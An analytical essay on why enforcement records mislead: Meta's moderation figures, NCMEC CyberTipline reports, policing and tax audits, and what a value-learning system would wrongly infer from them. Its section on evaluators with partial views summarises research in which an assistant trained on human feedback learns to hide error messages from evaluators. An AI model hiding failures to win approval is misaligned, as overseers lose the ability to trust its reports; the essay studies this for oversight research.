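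Removals fell sharply. Meta took down 3.4 million pieces of hateful content on Facebook in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. But EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* gives the same number for Facebook and Instagram combined. The table compares other Facebook figures with those for the previous quarter.

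| Facebook | Late 2024 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spam removed | 730 million | 366 million |
| Fake accounts removed | 1.4 billion | 1 billion |
| Prevalence of bullying and harassment | 0.06–0.07% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Prevalence of violent and graphic content | 0.06–0.07% | about 0.09% |

Spam removals halved, while the shares of views that went to bullying and violent content rose by only 0.01 to 0.03 percentage points. Using the midpoint of each range, those are relative increases of about 15% for bullying and about 38% for violent content.

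Prevalence can stay nearly level while removals fall sharply, because it depends on how often posts are viewed. Suppose 70,000 of 100 million views go to bullying posts, a prevalence of 0.07%. If Meta stops removing 2,000 bullying posts and each gets five additional views as a result, the extra 10,000 views raise prevalence to 0.08%. If each post got 500 additional views instead, prevalence would pass 1%.

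The spam and bullying rows also concern different violations, so one can't be used to check the other. Fake accounts allow a closer comparison because Meta reports both how many it acts on and how common it estimates they are. In a filing on disinformation in the EU, Meta (2026) reports action against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, a rise of 59%. Over the same period, its estimate of the share of daily users that were fake rose from about 4% to 5%. Social Media Today calculates that 4% of the users of all Meta's apps would be about 140 million accounts. Meta removes several times that number in a quarter, so most of the removed accounts must last only weeks. One spammer who makes a new account after every removal can add hundreds of entries to the count without much affecting the number of fake accounts online at any moment.

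### Mistaken removals and lost detection

Some of the drop in removals came from Meta making fewer mistakes. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 were wrong, excluding its action against large spam attacks, and it says it had halved mistakes in the United States by the end of March. Engadget notes that Meta didn't explain how it calculated this reduction. If Meta was counting mistakes rather than measuring their rate, it could have halved them by removing half as much content with the same accuracy. Social Media Today makes roughly this criticism.

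Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that automatic removals of harmful content fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after. Fewer mistakes can't account for most of that fall. If two in ten of the earlier removals were wrong, eliminating every mistake would still have left 28 million. User reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million, so they replaced little of the lost detection.

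Removals can also change for reasons unrelated to policy or conduct. In the same quarter, a software bug reduced Facebook's removals under its organized hate policy.

### Rules that changed with the enforcement

In January 2025 Meta also rewrote its rules on hateful conduct, and now allows some posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people that it used to forbid. This directly lowers measured prevalence. Suppose 1,000 of every million views went to posts that broke the old rules, and 400 of those views went to posts the new rules allow. Measured prevalence falls from 0.10% to 0.06% the day the rules change. If views of the posts that are still forbidden then rise by two-thirds, from 600 to 1,000, prevalence returns to 0.10%, and Meta can truthfully report that it is stable.

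SMEX, a digital rights organization, argues on these grounds that the figures for early 2025 aren't comparable with earlier ones. The argument is convincing for hate but less so for bullying, which Engadget points out is a separate category from the rewritten rules. Reviewers label a sample of content to estimate prevalence, whether or not the software flagged it, so SMEX's suggestion that prevalence understates harm because Meta's systems now flag fewer posts doesn't follow. Weaker detection lowers the removal count, while a narrower rule lowers both the count and the prevalence estimate.

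Meta could separate the effect of its new rules from changes in what users post by having reviewers label the same sample of content under both the old and new rules. The published totals don't separate users affected by the change from those who weren't, so they offer no comparison group like the counties that hadn't yet joined Secure Communities.

### Comments on members of Congress

An outside study found much larger changes than Meta reported in its prevalence figures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that monitors social media, collected nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change, and labeled them with language models. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) leads with the finding that violent threats quadrupled. But the sample also grew, from 2.2 million comments to 5.6 million, because Meta had started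 recommending more political content. The last two columns show Ynetnews's counts divided by the sample size.

| Kind of comment | Number before | Number after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 0.08% | 0.14% |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 0.31% | 0.54% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 0.71% | 0.71% |

As a share of comments, threats and hate rose by about two-thirds and bullying didn't rise. The fourfold increase matters more to a lawmaker who receives the threats, but the shares are better evidence of whether commenters behaved worse. Even the shares may reflect a change in who was commenting, because people who see a politician's post through a Facebook recommendation are probably more hostile than people who follow that politician.

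The Center put the accuracy of its labels at about 79%. If that figure applies to all comments, false alarms could easily outnumber real threats, which make up about one comment in a thousand. But a constant error rate wouldn't produce a rise by itself, so the share of threats probably did increase.

Meta told WIRED that hate speech prevalence stayed stable throughout 2025. Both findings could be correct, because comments on 100 politicians are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook. We can't tell from either finding how much of the increase came from lighter enforcement, because the political news, the recommendations and the rules all changed at about the same time.

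### Six quarters of violent content

The longest run of published changes since January 2025 is for violent and graphic content on Facebook, and Meta has given a different explanation for almost every change.

| Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
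| Second quarter 2025 | Increased | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely reviewer training and new workflows |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection software |
| Second quarter 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the explanation for the second quarter, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the latest figures. Measured prevalence has roughly tripled since the end of 2024, so the "small" change of early 2025 was the start of a large increase.

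How much of the rise is real depends mainly on the third quarter of 2025. If better-trained reviewers recognize violations that their predecessors missed, the earlier figures were too low. For example, if the new training doubled the share of violations that reviewers recognize, the comparable figure for late 2024 would be about 0.13%, and the rise to 0.205% would be a little under 60% instead of a tripling.

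Meta gave similar technical explanations for changes in its figures before the policy changed, so the later ones were not necessarily excuses for a policy that went badly. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed a rise in violent content on Facebook to better training of the people who label the samples. Its *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* (2025) attributed a fall in nudity on both platforms to adjusted detection software.

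Outsiders still can't check how large each effect was. In the second quarter of 2025, Meta wrote that an apparent increase in nudity on Instagram was due to better measurement rather than a rise in views. To know that, the company presumably had to compare the old and new methods on similar content. If it published the comparison, readers could adjust the earlier figures, as they can for the redesigned US crime survey.

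### Language models that remove posts and measure prevalence

Meta has since begun to change again both how it detects violations and how it measures their prevalence. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, dated March 2026, Meta announced that it was using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. The same report contains another break in the data caused by reviewers. Measured nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the fourth quarter of 2025, which Meta again attributed to training and workflows.

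The next report, with data to June 2026, shows the prevalence of nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Meta attributes the rise in violent content on Facebook to real-world events, and its prevalence also rose on Instagram, from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15%. Real-world events could explain a similar rise on both platforms, but so could a change in how Meta labels content, if it was made on both at once.

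When a platform uses similar models to remove posts and to measure prevalence, the measurement can miss the same posts that the removal missed. Suppose that, of 100 forbidden posts, a model removes 60 blatant ones and misses 40 that use coded language. Human reviewers who label a sample of the remaining posts would find some of the 40, but the same model would find none, and measured prevalence would be zero. A prevalence estimate is independent of enforcement only if the labeler makes different mistakes from the moderator. Regular checks by experts, like those at Pinterest, can reveal shared mistakes, provided the experts also read posts that the model labeled acceptable.

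Removal counts will also change. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes tests in which new systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the old ones covered about 80 languages. If Meta deploys them widely, recorded violations will probably jump among speakers of languages the old systems didn't cover, even if what they post stays the same. The models also change. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that staff have had to switch from Google's Gemini to Meta's own Muse Spark.

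### Public logs of moderation decisions

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to file a statement of reasons for every moderation action, and the European Commission collects these statements in a public database. The totals depend on how each company files, which makes it hard to compare platforms. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) and others that found limited reporting by platforms and missing information about the moderated content. A company that filed one statement per photo would appear to moderate more than a company that filed one per post. Meta's different counting rules for Facebook and Instagram already have this effect within one company. A platform that left out a whole class of decisions would seem to have better-behaved users.

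Even a complete record of enforcement can omit most harmful posts. Bluesky, a social network with nearly 40 million users, publishes every label that its moderation service applies. Singh and colleagues retrieved 10.7 million labeled posts from 2025, and about 89% of the labels marked pornography or other sexual content. The service typically applied the pornography label within about seven seconds of posting, but took a median of 8.4 days to label a post rude. When the researchers read 1,000 random posts themselves, they judged 4.5 times as many to be harmful as Bluesky had labeled. The implied detection rate of 22% is rough because the sample is small and the researchers judged the posts themselves, but Bluesky's log still leaves out most of what they considered harmful.

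### The missing CyberTipline reports

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, has run the CyberTipline since 1998. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of, but companies choose whether to search their services with NCMEC's list of known files. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, companies filed 21.2 million of the 21.3 million reports that year, and five of them filed more than three-quarters. Meta's quarterly figures add up to over 8.3 million reports from Facebook, Instagram and Threads, or about two-fifths of the total. A change to one company's software can therefore raise or lower the national total.

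Reports fell 43%, from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because companies began bundling related reports at NCMEC's request. When thousands of people share the same viral video, a company can now send one report about it instead of thousands. NCMEC later unbundled the 2024 reports to make the years comparable and counted 29.2 million incidents, according to the NZ Herald. Bundling therefore accounts for 8.7 million of the 15.7 million drop. The other 7 million reflect a real fall of 19% in the incidents that companies reported.

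NCMEC told a US Senate committee that the "likeliest factor" in that fall was Facebook's end-to-end encryption, which the company began introducing in December 2023. Only the sender and recipient can read an end-to-end encrypted message, so Facebook's software can't compare its images with the list of known files. Facebook had the largest drop of any company. Its spokesman responded that bundling had contributed significantly to the decline in reports. That is correct for the raw total, but bundling can't explain the fall in incidents, because NCMEC had already undone it.

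The timing and mechanism both support encryption as a cause, but the evidence from other companies conflicts. The NZ Herald describes a 20% drop in reports from X, Google, Discord and Microsoft, which encryption at Facebook couldn't have caused. In the same article, Alex Murray of Britain's National Crime Agency contrasts Facebook with other leading firms whose reports rose. If several companies without new encryption also reported less, encryption was probably not the only cause. Separate counts for Facebook's private messages and public posts would be a much better test.

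The 19% fall in reported incidents is not evidence that abuse declined. The same fall would have occurred if abuse had risen by 10% and companies had become about 27% less likely to detect it. The fall is equally compatible with stable or declining abuse.

Even the number of files attached to reports is a poor measure of separate offenses. Companies submitted 29.4 million images in 2025, 48% of them unique, and 26.3 million videos, 28% of them unique. Pictures of one child have appeared in submissions to NCMEC more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Sharing each new copy may be a new crime, but the total mostly reflects how widely old material circulates.

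### New duties to report

Encryption and bundling reduced the total number of reports, but a new law increased some types. The REPORT Act of 2024 requires companies to report online enticement of children and child sex trafficking as well as abuse material. Enticement means communicating with a child online in order to commit a sexual offense. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), platforms filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, more than 12 times as many.

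NCMEC attributes the 12-fold increase in trafficking reports to the law rather than to an equal rise in trafficking, and calls the new figures a more realistic reflection of the problem. The old figure was surely too low, because companies had no duty to report trafficking, but nobody knows how accurate the new one is. NCMEC also thinks better reporting by companies largely explains why reports of sadistic online exploitation, in which groups push children to hurt themselves or others, more than doubled in 2025.

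The categories aren't uniform either. NCMEC counted 1.4 million reports of enticement from all sources in 2025, while Meta's quarterly figures for "inappropriate interactions with children" add up to more than 1.9 million from its services alone. The two numbers don't contradict each other, because Meta's category is broader and can include trafficking or a child in immediate danger. But the difference shows how much a trend could depend on which heading a company picks.

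### AI-related reports in 2025

The steepest increase was in reports connected with generative AI. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a "wake-up call"* (2025), published in September, put these at 440,419 in the first half of 2025, up from 6,835 in the first half of 2024, a 64-fold increase. The announcement presented this among "sharp increases in new and evolving crimes", and a senior NCMEC official added that the statistics represented children experiencing unthinkable harm.

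In the full year 2025, NCMEC received more than 1.5 million AI-related reports, over 1.1 million of them from Amazon AI Services. Amazon had scanned datasets for training AI models and found what might be child sexual abuse material in them. Its reports contained no usable information about an offender or a victim. An image in a training dataset may be a photograph made without AI that somebody put online years ago, so most of the AI-related reports provide little evidence of what people did with AI that year.

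NCMEC breaks down the rest as follows, with each figure a minimum.

| AI-related reports in 2025, without Amazon's | Number |
|---|---|
| Abuse material in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it with uploads and prompts | 30,000 |
| Users altering abuse files with AI tools, without prompts | 145,000 |
| Other exploitation with AI, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |
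| Role of AI unclear | 133,000 |

These add up to about 330,000 for the year. Even if the other companies had filed all of theirs by the end of June, Amazon would have had to file about 110,000 of the 440,419 reports made in the first half. If the others filed evenly through the year, Amazon's share was about 275,000, or more than 60%. Scans of training data therefore probably also produced most of the 64-fold jump.

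Excluding Amazon's reports removes only part of the increase. About 182,000 reports in 2025 concerned people who possessed or made AI-generated abuse material, tried to make it, or altered existing files with AI tools. That averages 91,000 every six months, 13 times the total for the first half of 2024. AI tools had become better and more common, so a real rise in abuse is very plausible. But NCMEC began to track AI-related reports only in 2023, and we can't tell how much of the increase came from more companies searching for this material and marking it as AI-related.

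The CyberTipline's total rose from 20.5 million reports in 2024 to 21.3 million in 2025, but without Amazon's training-data reports it would have fallen to about 20.2 million.

NCMEC's *Data Insights* (2025) warns that the numbers represent "only a level of reporting", not "a prevalence measurement for certain types of crime" or a proxy for the number of children abused. Journalists and officials who quote the September announcement without that warning will mistake reports from one company's search of its own files for a wave of new offenses.

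Amazon's scans could still have produced a prevalence figure, because searching an entire dataset doesn't depend on suspicion or complaints. The only other figures needed for a rough estimate are the number of files Amazon scanned and the share of its matches that proved real when checked. Unlike the count of reports, this estimate would have a denominator, though it would describe the training data rather than the behavior of AI users.

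## What a value learner infers from enforcement records

A value learner that misreads a count of arrests will wrongly estimate what people want, and may act on that estimate. The size of the error depends on the model of human choice that engineers build into the learner. Value learning researchers mostly study robots and language models, and haven't tested their methods on arrests or takedowns. Applying their mathematics to policing and moderation is therefore an inference, and the districts and platforms in the worked examples are invented.

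### The choice model

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human behavior as a choice from a set of options, in which people pick better options more often but not always. With two options, doing something or not doing it, their formula reduces to

log(P(act) / P(no act)) = β × (reward of acting − reward of not acting)

The left side is the log-odds of the act, using natural logarithms. β measures how reliably people choose the better option. If β is zero, they choose at random, and as it grows, they choose the better option more consistently. With β = 1, half of people act when the net reward is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 12% when it is −2. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same formula to infer the net reward from how many people act, so if 73% of people do something, a learner that assumes β = 1 assigns it a net reward of 1.

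When an institution may punish the act, the net reward is the value of the act minus the expected penalty:

net reward = value − detection probability × penalty

Jeon and colleagues warn that the options a person chose from are often implicit. The engineer has to guess them, and a wrong guess can lead to a wrong reward. Enforcement records make a wrong guess likely because an arrest depends on both the suspect's choice and the officer's. A learner that models only one of them will attribute both choices to that person.

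### Records read as conduct

Suppose the act is worth 0.5 to everyone in two districts and the penalty is 4. Police detect 5% of violations in one district and 50% in the other, and they record every violation they detect.

| | Lightly policed | Heavily policed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | 5% | 50% |
| Expected penalty | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Net reward | 0.3 | −1.5 |
| People who commit the act | 57% | 18% |
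| Records per 1,000 people | 29 | 91 |
| Value inferred from the records | −3.5 | −2.3 |

People in the heavily policed district commit the act a third as often as people in the other district, but the police record it three times as often there, so ranking the districts by records reverses their true order. A learner that treats records as conduct infers that people in the heavily policed district like the act more, although residents of both districts like it equally. It also infers that everyone dislikes the act, because it counts every undetected violation as a decision not to commit one.

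The records contain two errors, and correcting only one can make the result worse. If the engineers know the penalty and the detection rates, and add the expected penalty back to the value inferred from the records, the estimates become −3.3 for the lightly policed district and −0.3 for the heavily policed one. The gap between the districts grows from 1.2 to 3.0. If they had perfect data on conduct but ignored the penalty, they would get 0.3 and −1.5, and conclude that people in the heavily policed district are more law-abiding by nature. They get 0.5 for both districts only if they first divide the records by the detection rate and then add back the penalty.

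Deterrence is a confounder here because it affects both conduct and records, which distorts any comparison between them. It also means that a value learner can't use a count of records to infer even how strict the policing is. With these numbers, records rise with detection to a peak of about 101 per 1,000 people at 35% detection, then fall because so few people still commit the act. If the police detected every violation, 3% of people would commit the act and the police would record 29 violations per 1,000 people, the same count as in the lightly policed district, where 57% commit it.

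An outsider who sees only a low count of caught offenders can't tell whether strict monitoring left few offenders and caught most of them (the black sheep) or lax monitoring caught a few out of many (the scapegoats). *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2016) analyzes this ambiguity for tax evasion, drug dealing, doping in sport and similar offenses.

More policing can increase arrests for some offenses and reduce them for others. In *Police Force Size and Civilian Race*, Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues (2022) studied 242 large American cities from 1981 to 2018, using federal hiring grants and a second count of officers to isolate the effect of police numbers. Each additional officer prevented between 0.06 and 0.1 homicides a year. Arrests for serious crimes fell as forces grew, but each additional officer made 7 to 22 more arrests for low-level offenses, mainly liquor violations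 and drug possession. Relative to population, this increase was 2.5 to 3 times larger for Black residents.

A learner trained on those arrests would infer that hiring officers had made residents keener on drink and drugs and less keen on robbery, though their tastes may not have changed. The fall in serious arrests probably reflects a fall in serious crime, since homicides fell too, but it is a response to the officers rather than a change in what people would do without them. The distinction matters if somebody uses the inferred values to predict what people would do under different policing. In the invented districts, a learner that observed a conduct rate of 57% under light policing and ignored the penalty would also predict 57% under heavy policing, where the true rate is 18%.

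Adding back the penalty also requires knowing what people believe about it. Buechel and Muehlheusser assume that potential offenders judge the chance of detection well. They note that people in an illegal market may correctly believe arrest is much less likely than outsiders think. But if residents of the heavily policed district believed their risk was 25% when it was 50%, 38% of them would commit the act. A learner that used the true rate for both corrections would then infer a value of 1.5 instead of 0.5.

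Penalties also arrive late. A shoplifter gets the goods today and the fine in three months, and many people give extra weight to the present, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that inverse reinforcement learning generally can't infer enough about such people's rewards to identify the best policy for them. A person who steals and regrets it might look the same in the data as one who steals and doesn't mind the fine.

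### Surviving data read as conduct

Engineers who train a language model on public posts have the opposite problem, since moderators have already taken some violations away. Let *v* be the true share of posts that break a rule, and let moderators delete a share *d* of those and nothing else. Among the posts that survive, the odds of a violation are *v*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *v*). Taking logarithms gives

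surviving log-odds = true log-odds + log(1 − d)

If 6% of posts on each of two platforms are violations, and moderators delete 90% of the violations on the first platform and 10% on the second, then deleted violations make up 5.4% of posts on the first and 0.6% on the second. A value learner that treats deletions as a measure of conduct would wrongly infer that violations are nine times as common on the first platform.

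| | Strict platform | Lax platform |
|---|---|---|
| True share of violations | 6% | 6% |
| Violations deleted | 90% | 10% |
| Share of surviving posts that are violations | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Shift in log-odds | −2.3 | −0.1 |
| Deletions per 1,000 posts | 54 | 6 |

Users of the strict and lax platforms behave identically, but a learner trained on surviving posts would infer that users of the strict platform value such posts 2.2 less than users of the lax one. A learner trained on the deletion logs would infer that they value them more, by about the same amount.

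Adding deleted and surviving violations gives the same total on both platforms, 60 per 1,000 posts. The strict platform deletes 54 of them and the lax one deletes 6. A company that keeps deleted posts and labels a random sample of the surviving ones can therefore estimate the total and correct for the difference in enforcement. Police can't do the same with arrests, because they have no record of the offenses they missed. Even the company's total leaves out posts that users never wrote because they expected moderators to delete them.

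Moderators also delete acceptable posts, and users delete their own. If a share *e* of the acceptable posts disappears, the shift becomes log((1 − *d*)/(1 − *e*)), so it depends only on the ratio of the two survival rates. In the Twitter audit, the shift relative to comparable neutral tweets was about −0.5 for scams and close to zero for hate. A learner trained on the surviving tweets would have underestimated how much people wanted to post scams, but not how much they wanted to post hate.

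These shifts also distort comparisons within one site. On Reddit, the removal rates for 2016 and 2017 give a shift of −0.42 for pornographic links and −0.04 for misogynistic or vulgar slurs. Both are small compared with the strict platform's −2.3. Where moderators miss most violations, the surviving data are a fairly good record of what people post.

Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that learns from the state of a room and can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. The carpet is spotless, so the robot infers that people avoid walking on it and that it should too. The inference fails if a cleaner washes the carpet every night, since people may then walk on it all day. But the cleaner's work is also evidence that somebody wants the carpet clean, so the robot would be right to stay off it even though it misjudged what most people do.

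### Sanctions read as disapproval

A value learner has reason to learn from sanctions directly, because they are among the few kinds of data in which somebody acts on an objection. A thief's conduct shows that the thief wanted a laptop, but not that the owner or the thief's neighbors objected. Most drivers exceed the speed limit on an empty road, and many of them still want the limit enforced outside a school. A learner that has only conduct can't distinguish what people approve of from what they do when it suits them.

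Sanctions are also more informative than their rarity suggests. Suppose a learner starts out undecided about whether an institution disapproves of some act. Staff punish 80% of the cases they notice if the institution disapproves, and 5% if it tolerates the act. The learner then observes ten unpunished violations. If it assumes that staff noticed all ten, the odds that the institution tolerates the act are nearly six million to one. If staff notice only 5% of violations, the same ten cases are very weak evidence of tolerance, with odds of about 1.5 to one.

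A single punished case multiplies the odds of disapproval by 16, whatever the detection rate. After ten unpunished cases and one punished one, the learner would therefore put the odds of disapproval at about 11 to one, provided that it knows how rarely staff notice anything. So conduct that goes unpunished is not necessarily approved. The usual model of a person with an off switch does not account for this. In Jeon and colleagues' version, the person can switch the robot off or do nothing, and doing nothing counts as preferring that the robot carry on. That assumption is reasonable only if the person is watching the robot.

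It is hard to tell whose disapproval a sanction reflects and how much of the enforcement pattern that disapproval explains. The choice model also applies to enforcers, who weigh the benefit of a sanction against the burden of imposing it. If an agency considers two acts equally bad, and punishing either has a benefit of 2 but a burden of 0.5 for the first and 3 for the second, its staff will punish 82% of the cases they notice of the first act and 27% of the second. A learner that ignored the difference in burden would conclude that the agency disapproves of the first act much more.

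American tax audits show how this could happen. When the IRS chooses which claimants of the earned income tax credit to audit, it appears to look for overclaimed credits rather than hidden business income, which is far more expensive to check. From the audits alone, a learner would infer that the government considers wrongly claiming a child worse than hiding business income, even though errors in business income cost it more. This inference would reflect the agency's priorities and auditing costs, which are a poor guide to what taxpayers, or even Congress, consider worse.

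Victims also consider the possible harms of calling the police. When the Secure Communities program raised the risk of deportation, Hispanic victims reported fewer crimes. The choice model represents this as a drop of 0.44 in the net reward of calling the police. A learner that treated calls as a measure of disapproval would infer that Hispanic victims now objected less to crime.

Pay and penalties can similarly affect enforcers. In Buechel and Muehlheusser's simplest example, the share of people who offend is 1 − *pT*, where *p* is the detection probability and *T* the fine, so the share caught is *p*(1 − *pT*). When the fine is 1, an inspector who maximizes detections chooses *p* = 50% and catches 25% of the population. If lawmakers double the fine, the inspector cuts *p* to 25% and catches 12.5%. Half the population offends in both cases. A value learner that counted sanctions would infer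 that disapproval had halved, even though lawmakers had doubled the fine.

Expectations also affect punishment. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how its performance compared with their expectations. In their model, the log-odds of punishment are the reward of the expected behavior minus the reward of the actual behavior. If an officer values an act at −1 and expects behavior worth 1 on a quiet street, the chance of punishment is 88%. On a street where the officer expects behavior worth −2, the chance is 27%, although the officer values the act the same. Real officers may do the reverse and punish more readily where they expect trouble, so the learner would need to find out whether expecting bad behavior raises or lowers the chance of punishment before correcting for it.

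### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Language models already learn from people with a limited view. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two outputs or courses of action, and training pushes the model toward what they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when the evaluators don't see everything the system did. The paper doesn't discuss police or moderators, but an evaluator with a partial view is in much the same position as an enforcer who sees only some violations.

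In Lang and colleagues' first example, a software assistant has to install two packages, and the evaluator sees only a log of the results. The assistant can hide error messages. If the second package doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or failed and hid the error. An evaluator who thinks hidden failures are unlikely will rate this log above one that shows the error, and training then rewards hiding errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation.

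In the second example, a successful installation normally adds nothing to the log, so the evaluator suspects that the assistant skipped it. The assistant learns to print a long, detailed log, which the evaluator dislikes reading but rates above no output. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, which means giving up real value to correct an overly pessimistic impression.

One of their theorems says that partial views lead to at least one of these two problems whenever training goes wrong in this way. The core of the argument is short. For any course of action,

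apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

When training selects a policy over a truly better one, the selected policy has a higher apparent value but a lower true value. It must therefore have a larger average overestimate than the better policy, which is deceptive inflation, or a smaller average underestimate, which is overjustification. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

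Lang and colleagues then asked whether a learner could do better if it had an exact model of what evaluators see and what they believe about the rest. It often can, but some ambiguity may remain. Suppose two outcomes look identical to evaluators, who consider them equally likely. Their feedback then depends only on the average of the two values. An evaluator who values the outcomes at 4 and 4 gives the same feedback as one who values them at 14 and −6, so no amount of feedback can distinguish these two evaluators, and a learner could end up pursuing the outcome worth −6. Formally, the ambiguity is the set of changes to the values that average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs and that some reward function could produce.

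Enforcement records are inherently ambiguous in this way, though this is again an inference. Neither an unnoticed violation nor an uneventful day leaves an entry. Someone who judges a neighborhood from its records can't tell the two apart, so a value learner can't infer from that person's reactions how much they would mind the unnoticed violations.

Lang and colleagues tested the adjusted method with a simulated evaluator in four settings. The standard method never found the best policy, while the adjusted method found it in three. It failed in the fourth because of the remaining ambiguity, and the researchers attribute one success to luck, since their theory predicted ambiguity there as well. The test was a proof of concept with a known evaluator and a handful of possible actions. Real evaluators' beliefs are much harder to specify, and people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complicated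 system.

Later work tries to relax that requirement. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, characterize when the ambiguity disappears and propose a condition, belief model covering, that is weaker than knowing the evaluators' exact beliefs. They make a preliminary suggestion that the internal representations of a large AI model, adapted to mimic evaluators, could stand in for those beliefs. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the two-option choice model for what annotators know and can judge. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* proposes a preference model that also includes what people believe the AI system can do.

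### What restores identification

A value learner can't infer both people's values and how those values lead to behavior from enforcement records alone, so it needs information or assumptions from outside the records. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve this problem.

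Known detection rates are the most direct remedy, and they give the correct value of 0.5 in both invented districts. The lower the rate, however, the more accurately the learner must know it. In the heavily policed district, assuming a rate of 49% or 51% instead of 50% would give a value of 0.48 or 0.52. In the lightly policed district, assuming 4% or 6% instead of 5% would give 1.1 or 0.15, so an error of one percentage point in the rate can throw the estimate off by more than the correct value itself.

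Skalse and Abate prove conditions under which inverse reinforcement learning with a wrong model of behavior still gets close to the true reward. They similarly conclude that, in general, very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the reward. This can happen when the learner infers value from log-odds. If 1% of people do something and the learner observes 0.1%, the data are off by less than one percentage point, but the inferred value is off by 2.3.

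Lang and colleagues are more optimistic, proving that small errors in what a learner assumes evaluators believe cause only small errors in the inferred values, as long as no ambiguity remains. The results are compatible because that theorem assumes the rest of the choice model is correct. Its error bound can also become very large when the beliefs come close to leaving an ambiguity. The invented district with 5% detection has a similar weakness, since its records only barely determine the value.

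Random inspection supplies conduct without needing a detection rate for it. It would show that 57% of people commit the act in one district and 18% in the other. If the learner also knows the detection rates that people face, and assumes that residents of both districts have the same tastes, it can solve for the value *u* and the penalty *T*:

u − 0.05T = 0.3
u − 0.50T = −1.5

Subtracting gives 0.45*T* = 1.8, so *T* is 4 and *u* is 0.5. One district alone would have given one equation with two unknowns.

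Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a more general result for people who make a series of decisions whose consequences unfold over time. With *n* situations and *k* possible actions in each, there are *nk* unknown rewards. But the probabilities of the actions in each situation must add up to 1, so perfect knowledge of behavior supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers. That leaves one unknown for each situation, and the learner can give it any value and still match the behavior exactly. If the learner observes people with the same rewards in two sufficiently different environments, it can recover the rewards up to an added constant, which doesn't affect their choices.

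This inference depends on the rewards being the same in both districts. If tastes can differ between them, a penalty of 2 with values of 0.4 and −0.5 fits the inspections just as well as a penalty of 4 with a value of 0.5 in both. Comparing one district before and after a change in policing is safer because the same people face both detection rates, especially if the police choose the timing at random.

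Independent sources such as victim surveys and self-reports can replace random inspection where nobody can sample violations. These sources also contain errors, but they still help a learner as long as the errors aren't correlated with where patrols go.

Without any outside measurement, engineers can model the enforcer explicitly and estimate that model along with the offender's. The economist Jonathan Feinstein did this for American tax returns in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (1991), using one equation for how much income a taxpayer hides and another for the fraction an examiner finds. Examiners varied widely in the fraction they found, which averaged about half. Scaling up their findings gave a tax gap of $83.7 billion for 1987. The IRS had estimated $84.9 billion by a different method, which relied partly on re-examining returns with extra information.

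Feinstein also explains when such a model fails. If evasion and detection each consist of an average level multiplied by the effects of various characteristics, the records determine only the product of the two averages. The learner can still estimate the effect of a characteristic that influences only evasion or only detection. The examiner's identity is one such characteristic, since it presumably affects what the IRS finds but not what the taxpayer has already hidden. A neighborhood usually affects both residents' conduct and the number of patrols, so records alone would give only its combined effect. To separate the two averages, Feinstein suggests having outstanding examiners review a set of reference cases and calibrating other examiners against their results.

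Other formulas can separate the averages without reference cases, but then the answer depends on the formula. Feinstein used his model to estimate that examiners found a smaller share of overstated deductions than of hidden income. Tax officials believe the opposite, because false deductions leave a paper trail. Feinstein is therefore cautious about the estimates of absolute detection rates and trusts comparisons between examiners more.

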